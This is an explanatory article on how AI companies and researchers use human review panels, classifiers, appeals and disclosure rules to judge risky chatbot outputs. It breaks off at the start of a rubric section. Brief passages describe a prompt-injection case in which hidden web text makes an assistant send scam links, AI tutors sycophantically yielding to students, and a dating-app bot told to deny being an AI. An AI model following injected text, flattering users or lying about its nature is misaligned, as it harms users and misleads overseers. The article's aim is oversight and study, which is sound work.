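# How human review panels judge high-risk AI outputs and hear appeals

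## What is a human review panel for AI outputs?

A human review panel is a group of people who judge the same AI output or conversation under written rules, and whose joint decision settles the case. Companies that run chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), leave most of their checking to software because people could read only a small fraction of the conversations. They bring people in when the software cannot settle a case or when a mistake could cause serious harm. Researchers who build safety tests also use panels to decide the right answer to a hard question before they grade a model against it. The companies describe this work only in outline, so an invented case is the easiest way to show how a panel works.

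### One case, from prompt to stored test

A user tells a chatbot that she is a nurse and asks how much of a common sedative would kill an adult. The chatbot cannot verify this. It gives her the dose range at which the drug becomes dangerous, a warning about mixing it with other medicines, and the number of a poisons helpline.

Anthropic works through almost the same request in its published guidelines for Claude. Refusing may be unhelpful and paternalistic towards a real nurse, but answering may harm a person at risk who has made the job up. Anthropic thinks Claude should comply unless something in the context, including the instructions of the business that deployed it, makes the claim implausible or calls for more caution. Claude should probably decline if those instructions warn that users may be emotionally vulnerable, and be more willing to answer if they describe an assistant for intensive-care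 teams. Because the same question can deserve different answers, anyone who later judges an answer needs to know the setting in which the model gave it.

In the invented case, the exchange goes through a classifier, an automated system that scores a prompt, answer or account for a kind of harm. The company chooses the score at which it acts. Here the score is high enough to raise a flag, which signals that the case may need review. The flag goes to a reviewer, a trained person who judges cases alone or as a member of a panel. Users can also raise flags by reporting a chat.

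The reviewer opens the case file, which contains the prompt, the answer, the surrounding conversation and the account history. The history matters because, as OpenAI explains of its own safety work, risk sometimes emerges only over time, through subtle cues. In this file the user has asked for help with ward rotas, which supports her claim. Three days earlier she also asked how long the same sedative stays detectable in blood, a question that could plausibly come from a nurse or from someone who means to poison a relative.

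The reviewer cannot decide and escalates the case, which means passing it to someone with more expertise or authority. Here that is a panel of three, one of them a pharmacist. Each reads the file alone and marks it against a rubric, the written criteria and scale by which reviewers judge a case. The rubric has questions about whether the model gave more detail than the context justified and whether the user's account shows an intent to harm. It also covers disclosures, which are notices telling the user that the speaker is an AI, what its limits are, or that people may read the chat. All three reviewers pass the answer. They split two to one on the user and remain split after discussing it, so the majority view prevails and the company suspends the account. Adjudication means settling a borderline or disputed case in this way, by a decision that then stands as the label or the action taken.

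The user appeals. (Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans of all kinds between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*.) She attaches slides for an overdose training session she was preparing for colleagues, and a reviewer who had no part in the first decision restores her account. The suspension was a false positive, an acceptable case wrongly treated as a violation. The reversal counts towards the company's overturn rate, the share of appeals that reverse the original decision.

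Last, an engineer removes the personal details and saves the exchange as a regression test, which the company reruns after every change to check whether an old error has returned. Anthropic has tested newer models on real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users shared anonymously through its feedback button. The newer models continued these conversations from the middle, so that Anthropic could see whether they recovered from an older model's poor handling.

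OpenAI confirms most of this path. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated flags, followed by trained staff who assess the activity in context and either find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation with "structured criteria", and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. Users can appeal. The panel itself is unconfirmed, because OpenAI does not state there how many people judge an escalated case, whether they judge it independently, or how they resolve disagreements. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives less detail, mentioning "human review" alongside classifiers without describing it. The three-person vote in the nurse's case therefore comes from research on safety tests, where such panels are well documented, and it is unknown whether live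 cases are judged the same way.

### Live casework and test panels

Live casework is review whose decisions affect a real user's account or safety. The mildest outcomes are a warning or a blocked answer, and OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* presents these as the usual outcomes, with bans only for egregious behaviour. Under newer measures, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

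Some actions are meant to help the user. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets an adult user name someone the service may alert. When software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, "a small team of specially trained people" at OpenAI reviews the situation and decides whether to send the alert. The most severe action is a referral to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 of these referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

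This work involves time pressure that testing does not, because a flag that nobody reads in time has the same effect as a decision to do nothing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that faces millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

People on a test panel grade a model's answers to improve or approve the model, and no user is waiting for the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, and that replies falling short of its standard dropped by 65–80% by its own measure. Experts in such a project may advise, write ideal answers or grade alone instead of acting as a panel. A language model that grades answers is called an AI judge. Before a release, Anthropic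 uses its own models to grade Claude's answers to safety prompts, and people check the grading.

The clearest example of a panel in the strict sense comes from *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark (a standard set of test items). Three safety experts inspected a portion of the items. Each expert independently chose one of three labels for an item before they compared their choices. For these items, the experts' adjudicated label overrode every judgement by a model.

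The independent first round lets researchers measure how much reviewers agree before they influence one another. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two reviewers who each pass 95% of answers at random will agree about 90% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer chance-corrected agreement, which measures how much reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce given how often each reviewer uses each label.

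Test panels can discard ambiguous cases, but live reviewers have to decide them. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models apply moderation rules to images with text, researchers queried two models twice each to get four provisional judgements per case. If the judgements differed, experts reviewed the case, and the researchers removed it if the experts still found it ambiguous. That is sensible for a test, since an item without a right answer can't be used to grade anyone. In live casework, someone still has to decide whether to close the nurse's account. Agreement figures from test sets pruned in this way therefore probably make the job look easier than it is.

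### How a panel differs from its neighbours

A single moderator can settle disagreements without a panel. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, gave one reviewer the cases on which two AI evaluators disagreed. It had a second role for checking whether each prompt could draw out a harmful answer, and a third for checking the category of harm. These checks address different questions, so no two people have to reach a joint answer to the same one. A panel costs more per case but provides a second and third opinion on the same point.

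Crowd labelling also puts many people on the same question, but they usually work separately, and a calculation such as a majority vote combines their labels. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ten annotators paid $12 an hour judged each sampled item to check labels that a language model had generated. Individual annotators matched those labels 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% of the time on model responses, for which the researchers also computed majority votes. Members of a review panel can hear each other's reasons and are responsible for the decision.

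The distinction between a review panel and crowd labelling is not always clear. One stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, used crowd labelling with an adjudicator. Three workers labelled each item and the majority label was used, but in 152 of 3,600 cases all three chose different labels and a senior researcher decided.

Paid raters of real chats have a different role. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors who read users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate and critique ChatGPT's replies. The contractors do not see usernames. Their ratings are used to improve the model, for instance by making it less sycophantic, and not to make rulings on anyone's account.

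Company boards are at the other extreme, weighing whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. An overview from OpenAI (2025) lists such bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). They might approve the chatbot that the nurse used, but they would not review her conversation as a case.

### High-risk and borderline

An AI output is "high-risk" if an error could do serious harm, and "borderline" if informed people applying the same rules could reasonably disagree about the right decision. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

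A user who describes a detailed plan to attack a named school tomorrow is a high-risk case but hardly a borderline one. A short story with crude insults aimed at a politician may be borderline under a harassment rule, but a wrong decision would have minor consequences. The nurse's question is both high-risk and borderline. Wrongly suspending her would cut her off from a tool she uses for work, and missing a poisoner could lead to a death.

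In its policies and enforcement procedures, Anthropic considers the likelihood and scale of misuse across physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, as well as harm to individual autonomy. The harm that refusing could cause also counts. Someone who has just swallowed too many tablets may ask the nurse's question word for word, and an evasive answer could put them in danger.

A reviewer can sometimes be sure of the right decision without knowing who the user is. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to give real help towards a biological weapon even when the person asking is probably working on a vaccine, because the harm from the rare attacker would be so large.

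Borderline cases are also hard to score. For its tests on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic sorted single messages into clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous groups. The ambiguous group included fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of the messages with clear risk and refused 0.075% of the benign ones. Anthropic gave no separate score for the ambiguous group and did not explain why, but a score requires an agreed right answer, which these messages lack.

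Fiction also caused disagreement when volunteers checked safety labels for *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a project on multilingual safety training. They mostly disputed items labelled benign, because some thought a fictional or softened scenario kept its harmful intent. Each language had only one or two volunteers, so this is weak evidence of where the line between benign and harmful falls.

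### What came from social media moderation

AI companies use many of the same moderation methods as social networks. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, blocklists, user reports, human review, warnings, account bans and appeals, along with hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Some AI services are also subject to laws for online platforms. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers the features of the company's service that fall under the European Union's platform rules, and describes both proactive detection and user reports.

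But a chat usually has one human reader, not the wider audience that can complain about a public post, so software has to find most of the cases. Review also intrudes on a conversation that the user may have thought was private. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox "No" when asked whether ChatGPT users know that people read their chats.

The company's model also wrote half of the exchange. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, argues that chatbots are products and that their makers must be held responsible for harm, as a charger's maker is when the charger starts a fire. A review may therefore end in a decision about the model's answer, the user or both. The nurse's panel approved the answer and suspended the user. If it had found that the user had done nothing wrong but the model had given her too much detail, the remedy would have been to change the model and leave her account alone.

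## Which conversations reach a human reviewer?

Most conversations with a chatbot never reach a human reviewer. A person sees one if software flags it, a user reports it, an investigator searches for it, or the company selects it at random to check its own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the automated routes in some detail. They say far less about how many flags people read, and they barely mention random sampling of ordinary chats.

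### The routes to review

Classifiers screen the most conversations because they can score them as they happen. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models. Some are ordinary models instructed to detect a particular violation, and others are trained further for the task. Several can run at once during a conversation, each detecting one kind of harm.

A lower flagging threshold catches more harmful conversations but also more harmless ones. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its thresholds in these descriptions.

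Reasoning models are slower classifiers that work through a written policy before reaching a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal one called Safety Reasoner. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out everything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner examines only that. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform the openly released version of Safety Reasoner. The fast classifiers and Safety Reasoner are both automatic, so a conversation can pass through them and end in a blocked answer without anyone reading it.

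Companies use hash matching mainly to find known child sexual abuse images. It can't recognise new images, so they pair it with classifiers. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, between January and June 2026. About 84% came from hash matching and 13% from a classifier for new images. According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, when a classifier detected a possible abuse image, the system temporarily removed the file and a human moderator decided whether it was illegal. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. If moderators checked every one, they would have reviewed about 700 a day, plus the files they found to be legal.

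ChatGPT users can report an answer by tapping the thumbs-down button and selecting "Safety or Legal concern" as the issue, according to OpenAI's help pages. But people who wanted a harmful answer have no reason to report it, and people in crisis may not think to report it.

Investigators look for misuse that these routes would miss. OpenAI has staff who search for particular kinds of abuse, such as fraud, and act on the accounts involved. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic tried to make such searches easier in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. They used a model to summarise individual interactions and then to summarise the summaries, so that a reader could notice a pattern that no single interaction reveals.

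People can't look closely at everything these routes produce. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Spending five minutes on each would have taken roughly 950 full-time reviewers, so software probably made many of the bans without human review.

### From flag to investigation

OpenAI described the stages most fully in April 2026, when it explained how it handles potential violence. After a conversation is flagged, reviewers assess it in context and either dismiss or escalate it. The most serious cases receive an in-depth investigation. Reviewers work inside secure systems and have limited access to information about the user.

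OpenAI also says a case can be "deprioritized", which presumably leaves it in the queue behind more urgent ones. Only a limited number of cases reach the in-depth investigation, and a few of those are referred to the police.

OpenAI is less clear about how often a flag leads to the first human review. In the April account, trained staff assess whatever the systems flag, but on a moderation page updated six days later, OpenAI says only that its team "may review" flagged content. OpenAI's usual warnings and blocked replies also appear to be automatic. The most likely explanation is that people review most flags for violence and a much smaller share of the rest, though OpenAI doesn't confirm this.

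Two kinds of case definitely go to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes "specialized pipelines" for users who appear to be planning to harm others, where a small team has the authority to ban accounts. Staff also review Trusted Contact alerts and aim to do so in under an hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). False flags waste staff time and can make that target harder to meet by delaying the review of real emergencies.

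### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false flags if the harm it detects is rare. In an invented example, a service handles 100 million conversations and 1 in 10,000 needs action, which makes 10,000 real cases. The classifier catches 95% of them, or 9,500. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags 99,990 of the 99,990,000 harmless conversations.

Reviewers therefore receive 109,490 flags, of which 8.7% are real. At five minutes each, they need about 1,140 eight-hour shifts to read them all.

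The share of flags that are real depends heavily on how common the harm is. If 1 in 1,000 conversations needed action, about 49% of the same classifier's flags would be real. A test set in which half the items are harmful is therefore a poor guide to the workload the classifier will create in live use.

A second filter can shorten the queue. For example, it might check only the flagged conversations and keep 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms.

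| Invented example | First classifier only | With a second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Flags sent to reviewers | 109,490 | about 14,025 |
| Real cases among them | 9,500 (8.7%) | 9,025 (64%) |
| False flags | 99,990 | about 5,000 |
| Eight-hour shifts needed | about 1,140 | about 146 |
| Real cases missed in total | 500 | 975 |

The filter saves nearly 1,000 shifts of reading, but it discards 475 real cases that the first classifier had caught, almost doubling the number missed. The company saves about 17 hours of reading for each real case it discards. That is probably a good trade for spam and a terrible one for plans to attack a school, so it makes sense to set the filters separately for each kind of harm.

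The 5% figure is also optimistic. Harmless conversations that mislead the first classifier are often confusing, such as one in which a novelist works out how a character poisons her husband. They may well mislead the second filter too, especially if the company trained both on the same labels.

Lowering the first threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false positives. If it raised the share of real cases caught to 99% and the false positive rate to 1%, reviewers would receive about 900,000 more flags, of which 400 would be real cases. Every threshold involves this trade-off, although a better classifier makes it less severe.

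### Routing by disagreement

Another way to ration reviewers' time is to have two or more AI judges grade the same answer and send reviewers only the cases where the grades differ. Researchers do this when they build tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe doing it with conversations flagged in live use.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, studied whether AI tutors stick to a correction when a student pushes back. In their scripted dialogues, the student might insist that the class notes support the mistake, or plead with the tutor not to call it wrong. The researchers labelled an answer sycophantic if the tutor gave in and endorsed or blurred the misconception. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as tutors, and each then judged all the answers.

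The two judges disagreed on 530 of the 4,529 usable answers. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 and decided that 520 were sycophantic and 10 were acceptable. They also read a random sample of 100 answers on which the judges had agreed. Two were unusable because of technical errors. Both judges had passed the other 98, but Kasneci and Kasneci overturned 10 of those decisions.

Disagreement was clearly a good signal, since 98% of the disputed answers were failures, compared with about 10% of the answers both judges passed. But the published counts imply that both judges passed roughly 3,900 answers. If 10% of those were failures, that group contained about 400, not far short of the 520 among the disputed answers. The 10% comes from a sample of 98, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 220 to 690. With 400 failures there, the overall sycophancy rate would be nearer 23% than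 the published 14.1%.

Judges can agree on a wrong verdict because they miss the same problems. GPT-5.2 labeled none of its own answers sycophantic, and it flagged only 120 answers overall, while Claude flagged 634. Almost every dispute arose because Claude flagged an answer that GPT-5.2 had passed. If the second judge had been as lenient as GPT-5.2, there would have been few disputes for people to read.

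The human verdict matched Claude's in nearly all the disputed cases, so reviewing them mostly confirmed the stricter judge. Reviewing the agreed cases uncovered failures that both judges had missed. Kasneci and Kasneci did the reviewing themselves and settled the labels by discussion, so some of the 10 reversals may reflect their own stricter idea of sycophancy. Even if half of them did, about 200 failures would remain among the agreed cases.

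*Who Judges the Judges?*, the Chinese-language safety benchmark, used a tiered version of this method. Three models first labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or disputed. When all three agreed, the researchers accepted the label and experts inspected a random 20% of the cases. When the models split two to one, a fourth model gave a provisional label and experts inspected 40%. When all three chose different labels, the fourth model did the same and experts inspected 80%.

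In the tutoring study, Kasneci and Kasneci read every disputed case but only about 2.5% of the cases where the models agreed. Compared with that approach, the tiered design gives a much firmer estimate of how often the models are wrong when they all agree, but it leaves a fifth of the most confusing cases with a label from a single model. The better choice depends on where the errors are, which nobody knows before sampling.

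Reviewing a sample also corrects only the cases in it. In the tiered design, 80% of the unanimous cases keep the models' label, however many mistakes the experts find in the other 20%. If they find many, the researchers need to review more of the unanimous cases or change the judges.

### Sampling what nothing flagged

Live casework has the same problem on a far larger scale. In the invented example, the first classifier misses 500 real cases among the almost 99.9 million conversations it doesn't flag, or about 1 in 200,000. A reviewer who picked from these conversations at random and spent five minutes on each would need, on average, more than 2,000 shifts to find one real case.

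If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 unflagged conversations was harmful, which would still allow for nearly 100,000 missed cases. A random sample small enough for people to read can expose a large failure, such as a classifier that someone has switched off or a new kind of misuse that has become common, but it can't measure how often the company misses a rare harm.

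Some groups of conversations are much more worthwhile to sample than others. The second filter in the example discards about 95,500 flags, of which 475 are real, so reviewers would find one real case in roughly every 200 flags they read. Conversations that scored just below the threshold are also worth sampling. A company can also run a slower, more capable model over a large random sample and have people read what it picks out. Reviewers then depend on that model just as they depended on the first classifier, so they should also read some of the conversations it doesn't pick out.

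Anthropic did something close to this in 2026, after it discovered that some of its traffic, from the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, had gone unreviewed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant for internal use had turned off both logging and the filters that block biological weapons content. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people.

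Anthropic then ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent in that period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A few conversations could have had both legitimate and harmful uses.

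People read 92 transcripts out of more than a hundred million exchanges. That is reasonable if Sonnet 5 rarely misses this kind of content, but according to The Next Web, staff read only transcripts that the model had flagged, so they couldn't tell how many it had missed. The 30 random transcripts were a check on whether the testing was genuine.

The episode also exposes a weakness in random sampling, because a company that samples from its logs will never pick a conversation that wasn't logged. Finding those conversations requires comparing the logs with the raw traffic. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

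There is little public evidence that AI companies routinely sample unflagged chats for missed harm. OpenAI said that in 2024 human raters periodically reviewed the outputs of its automated systems for accuracy, but it didn't say whether they looked at conversations the systems had not flagged. The contractors Cox described read ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but their job is to rate the quality of the replies.

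### What happens to user reports?

User reports could catch some of what classifiers miss, if somebody acts on them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested OpenAI's reporting form for users in the European Union and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

On 16 September 2025, researchers opened a ChatGPT account as a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They held one conversation about suicide and self-harm and another about eating disorders. When the chatbot did not readily answer, they sometimes told it that the material was for a presentation. The answers included fictional suicide notes and instructions for very low-calorie diets.

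The next day the researchers separately reported each of the 20 answers they considered most harmful. They watched the girl's inbox for two weeks and received one reply, seven days after the reports. It didn't identify the report it was answering, address the harmful content or offer a next step.

The test is good evidence that a user could report a dangerous answer through this form and hear nothing back. In a June 2026 version of the form, OpenAI tells people they "should receive a communication indicating your report has been received". If that standard already applied in September 2025, OpenAI failed to meet it for 19 of the 20 reports.

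It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone read the reports. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company reviews reports and closes them without further action when it finds no violation. OpenAI may have read all 20 and told the girl nothing. It may also have treated them as one complaint and covered them all with the single reply, since they came from one account on one day and concerned only two conversations. CCDH couldn't see which happened, or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result. The researchers also chose the answers and judged the harm themselves, and they didn't test the thumbs-down route inside ChatGPT.

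A report about a chatbot's answer may also fit badly into a system designed for content that users post. OpenAI asks on the form for any available web addresses, and it promises to notify the "content owner" if it takes action. When the model wrote the text, there is no such owner. That could explain some of the silence, though not the missing acknowledgements.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the findings, and nobody appears to have repeated the test. When *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) covered the results that October, the European Commission was still considering whether to place ChatGPT under the stricter tier of the Digital Services Act. The Commission has since done so and given OpenAI four months to meet the additional duties, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations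 under DSA*. These include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. The Commission also gained powers to investigate how the service works, so it could ask OpenAI what happened to the 20 reports.

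## What do reviewers check in the prompt, the answer and the disclosures?

A single case may require a reviewer to judge what the user did or intends to do, how well the model answered, and whether the user saw the right notices. OpenAI says its reviewers assess the flagged interaction, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. Its list doesn't mention the instructions a business gives the model, or the documents and tool results the model works from, though these can also change a decision.

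### The case file, item by item

In each of these invented cases, leaving one item out of the file leads to the wrong decision.

Reviewers may not be able to judge an answer without the prompt. "Yes, you can take both tonight" is fine if the user asked about two vitamins and dangerous if they asked about a sedative and a strong painkiller.

A reviewer who sees only the prompt can also misjudge the risk. For example, a user might ask a harmless-looking question about how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and the model might recommend mixing two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when combined.

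Earlier turns can change what a question means. For example, a user might write that their family would be better off without them, then ask twenty messages later how high a local bridge is. Giving the height would be a good answer without the earlier message, but here the model should withhold it, ask whether the user is safe and offer a crisis line.

Reviewers check the system instructions, which are the text a business gives the model before any user arrives, because the conversation alone may not show why the model misbehaved. For example, a chatbot on a dating app might insist that it is a real woman called Anna because the app's owner told it to deny being an AI. The company that supplies the model should then act against the owner as well as train the model to refuse such orders.

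Reviewers need to see documents and tool results when the model reads web pages or operates other software. Suppose an assistant sends a scam link to everyone in a user's address book, apparently on the user's orders. If the tool results include a web page with hidden text instructing any AI that reads it to send the link, the user is the victim of an attack called prompt injection and should keep the account.

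Account history can expose a pattern. A bank's marketing team might reasonably ask for a text message that sounds as if it came from a bank, but fraud is much more likely if the same account has asked for versions from nine banks in four languages in one week.

The model often had less information than the reviewer. If the model in the nurse's case had no access to her earlier chat about detecting the sedative in blood, the panel could consider that chat when judging her, but not when judging the model's answer. Reviewers can avoid hindsight by grading the answer using only the information the model had, before they open the account history.

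### Risk that builds up over time

OpenAI has begun to give ChatGPT some history from earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless on its own but worrying when combined with an earlier chat. A model trained for safety reasoning therefore writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health professionals advised on when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should consider it. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

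OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations. When the danger emerged within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When it emerged across several conversations, they improved by 39% and 52% respectively on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. These figures are good evidence that context helps, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still misses the danger. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

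The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters if human reviewers rely on the summaries. A summary might misreport a user's fear that his brother will hurt someone as a threat by the user. That mistake could make ChatGPT too cautious for a few replies, but it could lead a reviewer to close the user's account.

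OpenAI describes the summaries as context for ChatGPT and doesn't mention whether reviewers see them. Reviewers should probably have both the summary and the original messages. The summary shows what information the model had, which matters because failing to act on a clear warning is worse than answering without one. Reviewers can then check the original messages to see whether the warning was accurate.

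### Why the prompt and the answer need separate judgements

As in the nurse's case, the user and the answer can deserve different verdicts. If reviewers gave the whole exchange a single verdict of "violation", the company might punish a user for the model's mistake or retrain a model that had behaved well.

| Prompt | Answer | Invented example | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Safe | A novelist asks how police date a body, and the model explains in general terms | Close the case and record the flag as a false positive |
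| Harmful | Safe | A man asks how to track his ex-partner's phone, and the model refuses | Leave the model alone; consider a warning, a ban or escalation for the user |
| Harmless | Harmful | The user with the wasps' nest gets a recipe for toxic gas | Fix the model and leave the account alone; warn the user if they may still follow the advice |
| Harmful | Harmful | The man asks the same question and gets working instructions | Act on both, urgently, because he now has what he wanted |

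A prompt can be called "harmful" because the user asks how to hurt an ex-partner or because they ask how to end their own life. The first user may deserve a ban, but the second needs help, and a ban could cut them off from a source of it. Anthropic lists warnings, suspensions and terminations as possible responses to a violation of its policies, and none of these suits a user who has done nothing wrong and is in danger.

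OpenAI already grades answers separately from prompts in testing. For OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), AI judges checked whether the model's output broke the relevant policy, so a safe reply to a disturbing prompt passed. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model passed 27% of the tests involving signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the October version passed 93%. On requests for self-harm instructions, the pass rate rose from 81% to 89%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models handled badly, so failures are much rarer in ordinary use.

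An answer can pass this kind of test without being good. A curt refusal, for example, contains nothing forbidden but may leave someone in crisis without help. A reviewer's rubric therefore also needs to cover what a good answer includes.

### Disclosures as a check of their own

Reviewers check disclosures separately because an answer's quality doesn't show whether it includes the necessary ones. They check whether the user knew they were talking to an AI, whether anyone who later saw the content could tell that an AI made it, whether the answer made clear how uncertain it was, and whether a user in crisis learned where to get help.

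Reviewers may not be able to answer these questions from the messages alone, because a service may put its AI notice in a banner, its reminders in pop-ups and its crisis line in a box below the reply. The case file should record what appeared on the screen and when. It should also record the user's country or state and whether the company knew the user was a minor, because the legal duties depend on both.

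#### The European Union

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that a recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 but left the transparency duties in place.

Providers must design chatbots so that people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with some exceptions such as source code. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A reviewer can check whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI,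 but usually needs software to detect the marks.

The most useful source on the notice is the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Under these guidelines, one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or mentioning only that the system uses large language models. The Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as when users are distressed, want health advice or may become attached to an AI companion. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks or seems confused about it. The dating app's "Anna" would therefore fail by denying that it was an AI, even if the app had shown a notice at the start.

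Businesses that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, so a spell-check doesn't count. This exception applies only to published text, so a chatbot's provider must still show the AI notice even if staff could step into the conversation.

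#### US states

American states have focused on companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. General assistants may also qualify. California's definition exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025), and people use ChatGPT for much more than that. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) names OpenAI among the companies that could face liability under California's newer law, SB 1119.

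By June 2026, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island had laws requiring companion chatbots to give all users reminders every three hours, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon required them only for minors. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. New York's rules, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, already apply.

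| Law | Status in December 2026 | What a reviewer would look for |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Notice rule in force since 5 November 2025 | A notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours; a crisis referral if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | An AI notice if a reasonable person could be misled; a crisis referral; for known minors, an AI notice and a reminder every three hours to take a break |
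| California SB 1119 | Main child-safety duties start on 1 July 2027 | Periodic AI notices that a child can understand; a crisis referral; further steps if a child is in imminent danger |
| Oregon | Starts on 1 January 2027 | A crisis referral; reminders every three hours for minors |
| Washington | Starts on 1 January 2027 | A crisis referral, including for self-harm linked to eating disorders; reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors |

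California's SB 1119 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) deletes the duties towards known minors in the state's SB 243. The deletion has no specified start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement duties. A reviewer who checks a 15-year-old's chat in March 2027 will apparently have no three-hour reminder to look for under either law, but the general AI notice and the crisis referral will still apply.

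SB 1119 is also less strict about alerting parents than early coverage suggested. Lecher reported that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the text in GovBuddy, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

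Neither Article 50 nor the New York and California laws require a chatbot to state how uncertain an answer is. Reviewers check for this only if the company's own rubric includes it, even though an overconfident answer about a medicine could do more harm than a missing AI label.

### A short rubric, applied to two answers

OpenAI doesn't list its "structured criteria" in its public account, so this rubric and the case are invented.

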